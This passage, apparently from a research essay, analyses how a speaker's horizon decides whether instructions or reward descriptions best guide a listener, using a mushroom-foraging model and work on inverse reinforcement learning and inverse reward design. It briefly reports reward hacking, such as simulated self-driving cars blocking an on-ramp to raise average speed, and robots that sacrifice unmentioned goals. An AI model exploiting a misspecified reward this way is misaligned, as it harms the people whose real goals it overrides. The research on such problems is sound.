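| Green is +2 | −0.67 | 1.29 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.80 | **0.90** | **1.09** |

If the tourist has only this choice to make, the instruction and "spotted is +1" are equally good. If she has one more patch to visit, "spotted is +1" is better because it is useful there too. If the guide describes blue instead of spots, she loses 0.5 at this patch and gains 0.32 at each later one, so describing blue is better once there are two later patches. If he describes green instead of blue, she loses another 1.17 here and again gains 0.32 at each later patch, so describing green is better once there are four. At a horizon of 5 or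 more, the guide therefore helps most by describing green, a colour that neither of them can see.

Green and blue have weights of the same size, but telling the tourist about green is worth more in the long run, because a tourist who knows a good feature knows what to take. If she learns only that blue is bad, she can rule it out but still has to choose blindly between red and green.

### Simulations over all 84 patches

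The worked example uses one patch and a tourist who never makes a mistake. Sumers and colleagues simulated a near-optimal speaker (β = 10) at all 84 starting patches, with horizons from 1 to 10 and a listener who errs a little (β_L = 3). They compared speakers who could use only instructions, only descriptions, or both.

With a horizon of 1, instructions did best. They earned the listener the full 1.75, since the speaker simply named the best mushroom. Descriptions came close, because with only three mushrooms in a patch there is often a feature that singles out the best one. As the horizon grew, descriptions overtook instructions. In their shorter first account, Sumers and colleagues report that speakers with access to both kinds used descriptions exclusively once the horizon exceeded 2. (People who later played the guide also moved towards descriptions as the horizon grew.)

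In the worked example, the instruction and the true description would tie if the listener made no errors. She always follows the instruction and earns 1, but after "spotted is +1" she sometimes chooses wrongly and earns 0.77 on average. The exaggerated "spotted is +2" raises her average to 0.99. This fits the pattern in the first account, where speakers with short horizons often used instructions or exaggerated descriptions, and those with longer horizons preferred true descriptions.

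Instructions generalize poorly even when the speaker tries to make them general. In this forest, the future utility of an instruction is always a quarter of the named mushroom's reward. Naming the best mushroom in each patch earns the listener an average of 0.44 per later patch, a quarter of that mushroom's average reward of 1.75. The most general instruction available, "take the spotted green one", earns 0.75, compared with 1.29 for the description "green is +2". At the worked example's patch, a speaker limited to instructions would do better to name the absent spotted green mushroom instead of the red one in view only if the horizon were at least 5. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, speakers limited to instructions still favoured the present patch at long horizons, while those limited to descriptions showed little such bias.

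The first account also left out the division by H. This doesn't change which utterance is best, but it does change how reliably an imperfect speaker chooses it. In the worked example with a horizon of 4, "blue is −2" narrowly beats "green is +2". With β at 10, the speaker favours blue by about 1.7 to 1 if he scores the average per choice, and by about 7.6 to 1 if he scores the total. A speaker who scores the total becomes more decisive as his horizon grows, simply because the numbers get bigger. This may explain part of the very clean switch to descriptions in the first account.

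When Sumers and colleagues repeated the simulation with larger patches, speakers used instructions more often. An instruction can pick out the best option even if all nine mushrooms are present, whereas "green is +2" would leave the tourist choosing among three green ones. A given mushroom also turns up more often in larger patches, so an instruction to take it applies more often. With *n* mushrooms per patch, the future utility of naming one is (n − 1)/8 of its reward. For "take the spotted green one", that is 1.5 with five mushrooms per patch, below the 1.86 from "green is +2". With seven, the instruction is better, at 2.25 against 2, however long the horizon. The advantage of descriptions at long horizons therefore depends on the choices varying enough, and an agent that meets much the same options every time may need only a good instruction.

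### Patience, planning and autonomy

A horizon looks much like the discount factor of reinforcement learning, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step until it arrives. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of the discount factor. One is the time value of a reward, so that a mushroom *t* patches from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same mushroom today. The other is the chance that the process stops, in which case the tourist goes home after each patch with probability 1 − γ.

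Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove that the two give the same expected total, a result they trace to 1970. If the tourist may go home after any patch, she visits 1/(1 − γ) patches on average, a quantity that *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses to set the scale of the "effective horizon". Applied to the guide, this gives an average utility per choice of

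(1 − γ) · U_present + γ · U_future

which is the horizon formula with H = 1/(1 − γ). A guide who expects the tourist to go home after each patch with probability 1/5 should speak exactly like one who knows that she will visit five patches.

Patience and horizon are different facts about a person, even though their formulas match. A guide who cares about every mushroom the tourist will ever eat still has a horizon of 1 if he will be beside her at the next patch, because he can speak again there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share one reward function but discount the future differently. In its intensive care example, a doctor who takes patients off a ventilator aggressively gives more weight to immediate changes in their condition. The discount factor changes what the doctor does because an action now affects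 what is possible later. Picking a mushroom doesn't affect what is possible at later patches, so a guide picking for himself takes the best one in each patch however patient he is. His horizon affects only what he says to someone else.

In some research on learning from demonstrations, the horizon is a setting in the learner's own algorithm. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner with few demonstrations often does better with a horizon shorter than the expert's true one. A shorter horizon leaves fewer candidate policies and so less room to overfit, but the learner plans less far ahead. An intermediate setting balances the two errors. The guide's horizon is instead a fact about what he expected when he spoke, so the tourist can be right or wrong about it but can't adjust it.

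Planning depth is how many steps ahead someone thinks before acting, though *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* notes that the term has no single definition. In that study, participants traced a path on a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. They could solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem, but others led to a dead end unless they planned up to eight gems ahead. The tourist never needs to plan more than one step ahead, even if she visits a hundred patches. Conversely, someone who tells a chess program to play a particular move may have thought ten moves ahead, but the instruction covers only one choice.

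A shallow plan can also be a sign of limited time or ability. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both a person's goals and how much computation the person puts into a decision, and their estimates of computation for chess players correlate with skill. A short horizon doesn't imply such a limit, because even a perfectly rational guide who expects to speak again should concentrate on the patch in front of him.

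H, which Sumers and colleagues describe as a measure of the agent's autonomy, more exactly measures the autonomy that the speaker expects the agent to have. The real amount can be quite different. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In those sessions, each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The typical figure was about five for people whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at the task and twelve for experts.

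Five and twelve are counts of actions, not of the choices users had in mind. Many of the actions, such as opening a file or running a command, are steps in carrying out one decision and don't call for a fresh judgment about what the user wants. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The counts also don't show how many of the actions a user foresaw, since she may have chosen her words with one small edit in mind and got fifty.

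Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that agents' median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, and if users begin to allow more, old instructions could end up governing far more choices than the speakers had in mind.

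### Where the assumptions matter

The formula assumes that the later patches are unrelated to the present one, but real choices often repeat. Suppose the tourist stays in one part of the forest, and each later patch has an even chance of holding the same three mushrooms as the first. The present patch then counts for at least half of the total, however long she forages. Even if she never stopped, the guide should speak as if his horizon were 2 and say "spotted is +1". A speaker can therefore sound short-sighted because he expects the same choice to come up again. For example, a person who books the same commuter flight every week has little reason to explain what she would want on a long journey.

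The speaker also has to know what the later patches are likely to hold. If no green mushrooms grow in this forest, "green is +2" is useless. Only 20 patches are possible, and most of the mushrooms in them are bad. "Take the spotted red one" now has a future utility of −0.2. "Spotted is +1" has −0.3, because it sometimes leads the tourist to the spotted blue mushroom, and "blue is −2" does slightly better than either, at −0.1. At the worked example's patch, the instruction to take the spotted red one is therefore the best thing to say for horizons up to 5. It ties with "blue is −2" at 6 and is worse from 7 onward. The switch at H = 2 is for a forest where all nine mushrooms are equally common, and there is no reason to expect the same number in other forests.

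A listener can also be wrong about the options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that misjudge which options a person was choosing from. Different mistakes affected the inferred reward differently, and some made no difference on average. This problem doesn't arise in the mushroom model, because the tourist sees the same first patch as the guide. But an assistant that reads "take the cheaper one" in an old message may not know which two options the writer meant.

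A guide who knows the tourist's route can consider only the patches on it, instead of averaging over all patches. Suppose the tourist will visit just one more patch, the one from earlier with a green striped mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a blue spotted one (−1). "Spotted is +1" was the best utterance for a horizon of 2, but here the tourist would gain 1 and then lose it on the blue mushroom, for an average of 0. The instruction and "blue is −2" both average 0.5. Similarly, a traveller who has her next three trips in her calendar may use words that suit those trips but not travel in general.

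The number of later choices may depend on the advice. If the tourist comes back for help as soon as a mushroom makes her ill, good advice keeps her away longer than bad advice, so the guide can't treat H as a fixed number. Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that this is common in practice, since an agent's actions usually affect when its task ends.

The most artificial restriction is that the guide speaks only once. With two sentences he could say "take the spotted red one" at the patch and "green is +2" as the tourist leaves. For a horizon of 5, that would earn her 1.23 per patch, against 0.90 from the best single sentence, and he would no longer have to choose between helping her at this patch and helping her at later ones. Sumers and colleagues list longer exchanges as future work. *Must AI Spell It Out?* moves toward this with a program that plans a series of alerts while the situation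 changes. Saying less about a problem that the listener can resolve alone leaves time for one that needs explaining, so the program has to divide speaking time across the whole series. Earlier planners of this kind had been used only with simulated listeners, which always fill in what is missing and don't account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something.

People who work with coding agents speak to them again during a task. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, although they were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If a user expects to be asked, or to step in when something goes wrong, she can reasonably talk only about the choice in front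 of her. Each instruction then covers only the period until she next expects to speak, which may be much sooner than the end of the task.

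## What goes wrong when an utterance is read as the whole reward

At the first patch, the guide says "spotted is +1" and the tourist takes the spotted red mushroom. Suppose she now believes that spots are worth 1 and that colours, stripes and solid caps are worth nothing. This is the complete-reward reading, which treats what the speaker mentioned as the whole reward function and gives every unmentioned feature a weight of 0.

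Her next patch holds a spotted blue mushroom, a solid green one and a striped red one.

| Mushroom | What she thinks it is worth | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted blue | 1 | −1 |
| Solid green | 0 | +2 |
| Striped red | 0 | −1 |

She takes the spotted blue mushroom and gets −1 when she could have had 2, a loss of 3. The guide's sentence was true and right for his own patch, where he didn't need to mention green or say that blue lowers a mushroom's value more than spots raise it.

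In 18 of the 84 possible patches, an unspotted mushroom beats every spotted one, and a tourist who follows the spots loses 1.83 points on average in those patches. She still does better than she would without the sentence, but her average over all 84 patches is 0.64, well below the maximum of 1.75.

### The argument and its weak points

The failure follows from three premises:

1. The speaker chose the words for the options at hand.
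2. Many reward functions rank those options in the same way.
3. Later option sets differ in features that did not matter to the first choice.

A listener who treats the words as the whole reward will therefore choose badly from some of the later sets of options. Each premise is open to an objection.

People often generalize on purpose, so they don't always choose their words for the options at hand. Someone who tells a new assistant "I never take overnight flights" plainly has later trips in mind. In the forest, a guide with a horizon of 5 or more would say "green is +2", and a tourist who took that for the whole reward would do much better, averaging 1.29 per patch. She would never lose reward by choosing a green mushroom over one of another colour, because the worst green mushroom, the striped one, is worth +1, the same as the best of the others, the spotted red one. She would still fall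 0.46 short of the maximum, because she would have to guess between two green mushrooms, or between red and blue ones where nothing green grew. So a deliberately general statement can be safe to follow without being complete, though this also depends on the weights. If spots were worth +3, a spotted red mushroom would be better than a solid green one.

The second premise can be checked by counting. Of the 15,625 reward functions with whole-number weights from −2 to +2, 1,815 rank the three mushrooms at the guide's patch in the true order. One of these matches the true weights except that green is worth −2. It gives all three mushrooms their true rewards because none of them is green, so the tourist could not distinguish it from the true reward function at that patch. At the next patch, though, it would make the spotted blue mushroom one of the two best choices instead of a mistake.

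Some option sets, however, nearly fix the reward. If all nine mushrooms grew in one patch and the guide ranked them, including ties, only three of the 15,625 reward functions would fit. These three differ only by a constant added to all three texture weights, so they lead to the same choice in every patch. The objection succeeds when a listener gets a full ranking of a varied set. It is weaker when she sees only a choice, since 900 reward functions make the spotted green mushroom the single best of the nine. It fails for a literal listener who hears one description, because that description fixes only one weight however many mushrooms are in view.

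Later choices may also resemble the first. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the same task repeats, a learner can copy the first demonstration without needing to know the reward. Suppose nine in ten of the tourist's later patches are the same as the guide's, and the tenth could be any of the 84. She then loses about 0.11 points per patch by following the spots, instead of 1.11. But she gets no warning when an unusual choice comes up, because she believes the utterance already told her the whole reward.

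### The same choice with different doubts

The literal listener that Sumers and colleagues define would have taken the spotted blue mushroom too. She expects 0 from every feature she hasn't heard about, so her expected rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the same as in the complete-reward reading.

The match holds at every patch. The reward is a sum of weights, so the expected reward is the sum of the expected weights, and a weight that she expects to be 0 adds nothing, just like one that she knows to be 0. Her mistakes depend only on expected rewards, so they match too. The two listeners would choose differently if the literal listener expected an unmentioned feature to have a weight other than 0. For example, she might assume that a traveller dislikes high prices even if he hasn't mentioned price.

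The two differ in how sure they are. The complete-reward reader is certain that the spotted blue mushroom is worth 1 and the others 0. The literal listener thinks the spotted blue mushroom could be worth anything from −1 to 3, and each of the others anything from −4 to 4. She estimates a 44 per cent chance that one of the others is better.

This gives her a reason to call the guide. Learning which mushroom to take would raise her expected earnings from 1 point to 1.94, so a call is worth up to 0.94 points to her. The complete-reward reader sees no reason to call, even if the call is free.

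Caution would not have helped her at this patch, because a listener who chose the mushroom with the best worst case would also take the spotted blue one, which can't be worth less than −1. Caution helps more where she can leave without picking anything. In a patch with no spots, the complete-reward reader sees three harmless mushrooms, while the literal listener sees three that could each be worth −4. The literal listener will walk on if she fears poison more than she enjoys a good mushroom.

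The two readers differ most after the mistake. The spotted blue mushroom is worth −1, and since spots are worth +1, the literal listener can work out that blue is worth −2. Knowing both weights raises her average in later patches from 0.64 to 1.36. A complete-reward reader who is certain of her reading learns nothing from the taste, because she has given every other reward function a probability of zero. She has to attribute the result to a bad specimen and will take the next spotted blue mushroom as well.

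### What one option set can reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. The first, representational unidentifiability, is that different numbers can represent the same preferences, as when someone counts in cents instead of dollars. This does no harm, because the choices are the same in every setting. The three reward functions that fit a ranking of all nine mushrooms differ in this way. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is that two rewards may lead to the same behaviour in the setting the learner has seen but to different behaviour elsewhere. This second kind hurts the tourist, and seeing the expert in another setting can reduce it.

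In the forest, the best choice at any patch depends on four numbers: how much better green is than red, red than blue, spotted than solid, and solid than striped. A patch with three mushrooms gives only two independent comparisons, so even if the guide told the tourist exactly how much better each mushroom was than the next, the tourist could not work out all four numbers from one patch.

Two patches together can show how much better one feature is than another. At the guide's patch, the spotted red mushroom beats the striped red one by 2, so spotted is 2 better than striped. At the next patch, the spotted blue mushroom and the striped red one are equally good, so red must be 2 better than blue to make up for the stripes. At the guide's patch, the spotted red mushroom also beats the solid blue one by 3. Colour accounts for 2 of that, so spotted is 1 better than solid, and solid is therefore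 1 better than striped. The solid green mushroom beats the striped red one by 3, of which texture accounts for 1, so green is 2 better than red.

Amin, Jiang and Singh study a learner that does many tasks for the same person. The person has a fixed reward that applies to every task, such as courtesy on the road, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. For each task, the learner proposes what to do. If its proposal falls short of the person's best option by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows it what to do instead, and that counts as one mistake.

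If a learner can choose its own tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε). It adds known bonuses to the options and observes whether the person's choice changes, halving the range of possible weights each time. The tourist could similarly put money beside a mushroom and find the amount at which the guide changes his mind.

If the tasks come in an arbitrary order, the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where *d* is the number of weights. No learner can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. The upper bound is no use in a world as small as the forest, because it comes to about 300 mistakes, while a tourist who memorized the right answer for each patch would make at most 84. The bound is useful when a few features combine into far more option sets than anyone could memorize.

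Amin and colleagues also show why varied options matter. If every option has the same amount of some feature, no choice among them can reveal that feature's weight. If the options differ only slightly in a feature, the guarantee on the learner's accuracy is correspondingly weaker.

The reward is more ambiguous in tasks where one action affects the next. A reward that gives a chess player points for reaching a good position and subtracts them later leads to the same play as one that gives points only for winning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general result that a learner cannot rule out such adjustments from behaviour in one environment, however much data it has.

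*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test of whether the behaviour of experts in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant. Identification is easier when the reward is a sum over a few known features. But if part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. Still, the paper gives conditions under which a reward that fits two experts leads to the best behaviour in a third environment, even if it is not the true reward.

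These results depend on the experts behaving exactly as modelled. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case in which two environments pass the test, but both experts are only nearly optimal for the learned reward. That reward performs very poorly in a new environment. A wrong assumption about how far ahead the experts look can also produce a reward that transfers poorly. In a toy example by Yao and colleagues, any assumed pair of discount factors yielded a reward that explained two experts' behaviour, but about 40 per cent of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

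### When the agent changes its own options

Unlike the tourist, an agent that acts on the world can create unfamiliar situations itself, which makes the third premise harder to avoid.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. If this process converges, every omitted attribute therefore ends up at its minimum.

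One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their stated reward covers only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 5 and none can fall below 0. Maximizing the stated reward raises revenue and engagement to 7.1 each and cuts the other two to 0. The stated reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the designers care about falls from 20 to 14.1.

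Leaving an attribute out of the reward is guaranteed to harm the person only if extreme trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile and the omitted attribute can fall far enough to matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that an incomplete reward can be useful. If the robot doesn't waste resources and its reward covers the attributes that matter most in the current state, small improvements in that reward make the person better off. Once the state has changed enough, the person has to name new attributes. This is a reason to mention the features that matter now, provided the speaker can soon give another instruction.

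They also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute as it is. Any gain in a suitable stated reward is then a real gain. This robot takes silence as a request to leave something alone, whereas a robot that reads the utterance as the complete reward takes it as indifference. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has named.

Naming every feature would not be enough either if the weights were wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may value meals so highly that it sacrifices satisfaction completely. They prove that such rewards exist under certain conditions, but do not establish how often training would produce one.

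### Learning from what people leave out

Some learning methods deliberately treat unmentioned features as irrelevant, because doing so saves a great deal of data. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, developed one for learning rewards from comparisons. The usual approach shows a person two options, asks which is better, and adjusts a reward function R̂ until it predicts the answers. The predicted probability that the person prefers option *a*₁ to *a*₂ is:

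P(a₁ ≻ a₂) = exp(R̂(a₁)) / (exp(R̂(a₁)) + exp(R̂(a₂)))

Peng and colleagues add two kinds of information. First, they ask about individual features, such as whether the person prefers the colour of one mushroom to the colour of the other. The learner minimizes a weighted sum of its errors on whole options and on features:

loss = (1 − β) · loss on options + β · loss on features

They found that β = 0.5 worked best. Second, they ask which features mattered to the choice and use the answer to create new training pairs:

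1. Treat every feature that the person didn't mention as irrelevant to this comparison.
2. Swap the values of one or more of these features between the two options.
3. Keep the person's original answer as the label for the new pair.
4. Repeat for every combination of the unmentioned features.

For example, suppose a person prefers an option with the values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and says that only the first feature mattered. The method adds a pair in which the person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1). If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, a single answer yields 31 extra pairs.

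Peng and colleagues assume that an unmentioned feature doesn't matter in this comparison, so they swap only the values that the two options already have. This is more cautious than assuming that the feature never matters, which would have let them give it any possible value.

The first test of the method used simulated users who judged mushrooms with six features, each with three possible values. One, three or all six features affected the reward. The full method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than learning from ordinary comparisons did, and it also did better than versions with only one of the two additions. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, as one would expect, because a person who mentions that feature has mentioned everything that affects the reward.

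The simulated users named every feature that affected the reward, so these tests could not show what happens when a person leaves out a feature that matters. A second test used people's written descriptions of flight preferences, and GPT-4 picked out the features they mentioned. The full method again beat ordinary comparisons across 20 reward functions. Each of the eight flight features had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. If these weights were equally likely, more than six features would typically have mattered, and people probably didn't mention them all. The result therefore suggests that the method can tolerate some omissions, although the test doesn't show how well it learned the weights of the omitted features.

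Peng and colleagues also had 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, answer 30 queries each about mushrooms. Their answers trained accurate rewards, much as the simulated ones had. People who had to compare every feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. People who also described what mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration, though with groups of 12 the study could detect only a fairly large difference. All the participants worked from a reward function the researchers gave them, so they could look up which features counted, which someone expressing her own tastes can't do.

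### Correct labels and a wrong weight

The swaps can erase a real preference. For example, suppose the guide compares a striped green mushroom (+1) with a spotted blue one (−1), prefers the green one, and mentions only colour. Swapping the textures produces a spotted green mushroom (+3) and a striped blue one (−3). The green one is still better, so the label is correct for both pairs.

Let *x* be the learned advantage of green over blue and *y* the learned advantage of spotted over striped. The true values are 4 and 2. In the original pair, the green mushroom leads by x − y, and in the swapped pair it leads by x + y. The loss on the two pairs is:

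log(1 + exp(−(x − y))) + log(1 + exp(−(x + y)))

For any fixed *x*, this is smallest when y = 0. Starting from the true weights, training would therefore reduce the value of spots to zero. The learner would then have no preference between a spotted green mushroom and a striped green one, although the first is worth 2 more.

The swap also helps here. The winning mushroom happened to be striped, so the original pair alone would have wrongly suggested that stripes are better than spots, and the swapped pair cancels that impression. If the winner had been spotted, the swap would have cancelled the correct impression that spots are better than stripes.

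A comparison that depends on texture can restore the lost weight, but the other comparisons weaken its effect. Suppose there are ten comparisons like the one above, each with its swapped pair, and one in which the guide prefers a spotted green mushroom to a striped green one. If *x* stays at its true value of 4, the best fit for *y* is about 0.8 instead of 2. A direct question about texture would also help, so the full method has some protection that the swaps alone don't provide.

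The labels can be wrong if the speaker mentions a minor feature and leaves out a more important one. At his patch, the guide prefers the spotted red mushroom to the solid blue one and mentions spots. Swapping the colours gives a spotted blue mushroom (−1) and a solid red one (0). The method labels the blue one as better, which puts the tourist's mistake into the training data.

Later methods are less strict about features that an instruction leaves out. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to carry a mug according to instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered. One version of the learner set the rest to zero, while another was only penalized if its reward depended on them. When the marks contained errors, the first version did poorly, but the second still did well.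 The language model made worse errors with vague instructions such as "Stay away", missing about 9 per cent of the relevant numbers, compared with none for clear instructions.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that builds its list of relevant features as it learns. A language model proposes features, the learner fits their weights to the demonstrations, and these steps repeat to find any features still needed to explain what the person did.

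Both methods can recover a feature that the words left out, but only with demonstrations. The tourist has only the guide's sentence, but she knows he chose it over other things he could have said. Inverse reward design and pragmatic inference start from that choice.

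## Recovering the reward from the speaker's choice of words

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function an engineer writes for a robot as evidence of what she wants. How much the function reveals depends on the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot, Rob, that has to reach a target quickly. She expects Rob to cross dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and makes grass slightly worse than dirt. Rob later comes to some lava, which Alice hadn't thought of and gave no penalty. If Rob treats her reward as complete, it drives straight through the lava.

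### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice tends to write rewards that make Rob behave well in the environment she has in mind, which they call the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights she writes down, *w* the weights she really has, and M the training environment. If Rob follows w̃ in M, its routes cover a certain average amount of dirt, grass and so on. Call this list of averages φ̃. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

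P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · (w · φ̃))

The product w · φ̃ is the true reward that Rob earns on average by following what she wrote. This is the speaker's rule from the first section, applied to a written reward instead of a sentence, and β sets how good Alice is at writing rewards. Rob runs the rule backwards:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · (w · φ̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by it keeps Rob from favouring weights just because they make every route score highly.

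No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore cancels out, and Alice would have written the same reward whether she thought lava harmless or disastrous. Rob's beliefs about lava don't change if they were initially independent of its beliefs about grass and dirt.

Rob might still cross the lava even if it is unsure how lava affects the reward. Suppose lava's weight could be any whole number from −2 to +2, all equally likely, and a short cut across one lava tile saves half a point. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have Rob sample possible weights and pick the route that does best in the worst case. Here Rob goes around the lava, because the short cut could lose 1.5 points.

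*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an expert's demonstration left the reward of one tile unknown. A robot that planned with average estimates valued crossing the tile at 8.0 and going round it at 5.2. When it maximized the average minus two standard deviations instead, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the robot went round.

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this caution would also make Rob avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The worst case also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If one option scores 0 under all weights, a cautious robot chooses it unless another option is better under every weight it considers. The researchers got the best results by measuring each route against the average behaviour in the training environment.

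### Tests in Lavaland

The method was tested on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, though she could just as well have used the other. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. With two sensors, the robot that used inverse reward design cautiously headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

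A harder version had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each tile, and Alice's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava. Every method did much worse when Alice's reward used the output of a classifier for only those three terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

All the designers in these tests were simulated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of error and left for later any study of real designers, whose mistakes may be systematic. Their method also can't recover a reward outside its set of candidates. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue light, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would express what Alice wants.

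### Rewards that fail even in training

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study tasks where it does not. In one, a designer wants traffic to flow and rewards vehicles' average speed. The self-driving cars then block an on-ramp so that other vehicles can't join the highway. The reward fails in the environment it was written for, so a robot that assumed it worked well there would learn the wrong goal.

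The method keeps the written reward and adds a correction, based on comparisons between the behaviour the current reward leads to and the behaviour of an older or simpler policy. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the correction is meant to leave it unchanged. Where the ranking is wrong, the correction favours lowering the reward for the bad behaviour over raising it for the good. On four benchmark tasks, the repaired rewards matched or beat those from the alternative methods. A computer generated the comparisons from the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works with people's judgments.

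Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, raise the deeper objection that there may be no single true reward for a robot to recover. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but its supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward that makes the robot press the safe switch will therefore seem wrong to her. They propose instead inferring which states she expects the robot to reach or avoid, and asking her questions where needed.

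The example is less general than it looks because its reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would be right no matter how the switches work.

Inverse reward design does not change Rob's beliefs about lava, so better beliefs must come from another source. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to supply a person's broader intent. If someone keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, a robot may learn to avoid laptops, even though the person wants to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. The model can infer this from general knowledge, which Rob could also use to learn that lava is dangerous. General knowledge helps less with personal taste, such as whether this guide likes green mushrooms.

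### A guide with a known horizon

The guide's sentence corresponds to Alice's written reward, and the patch in front of him to her training environment. Sumers and colleagues define a pragmatic listener who knows the guide's horizon:

L₁(w | u, A, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, A, H) · P(w)

This listener is the pragmatic listener from the first section, but her model of the speaker now includes his horizon. With a horizon of 1, the speaker considers only one known option set, just as Alice considers only one known environment in inverse reward design. Inverse reward design has no counterpart to a longer horizon.

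Suppose the patch has a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one. The horizon is 1, and the guide says "Take the spotted red one." For simplicity, suppose he says this only if that mushroom is the single best of the three. The tourist can then make two comparisons:

- The spotted red mushroom beats the solid red one. Both are red, so spotted must be worth more than solid.
- The spotted red mushroom beats the striped blue one, so spotted and red together must be worth more than striped and blue together.

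The second comparison doesn't show that red is better than blue, because a large advantage for spots over stripes could explain the result. Neither comparison involves green, so she learns nothing about it.

Of the tourist's 15,625 candidate reward functions, 3,585 satisfy both comparisons. If she considers these equally likely, she can average each weight over them. The table also shows what she would conclude if she assumed an extremely long horizon and a guide who could only give instructions. Such a guide would name the best of all nine mushrooms, wherever it grew.

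| | Green | Red | Blue | Spotted | Solid | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average estimate, assuming H = 1 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 1.26 | −0.87 | −0.53 |
| Average estimate, assuming a very long horizon | −0.83 | 1.33 | −0.83 | 1.33 | −0.83 | −0.83 |

With the right assumption, H = 1, she learns that spots are good and gets a weak hint that red is better than blue. Her estimate for solid is too low, even lower than her estimate for striped. The solid mushroom lost to another red one, so it must have lost because of its texture, whereas the striped mushroom may have lost because it was blue.

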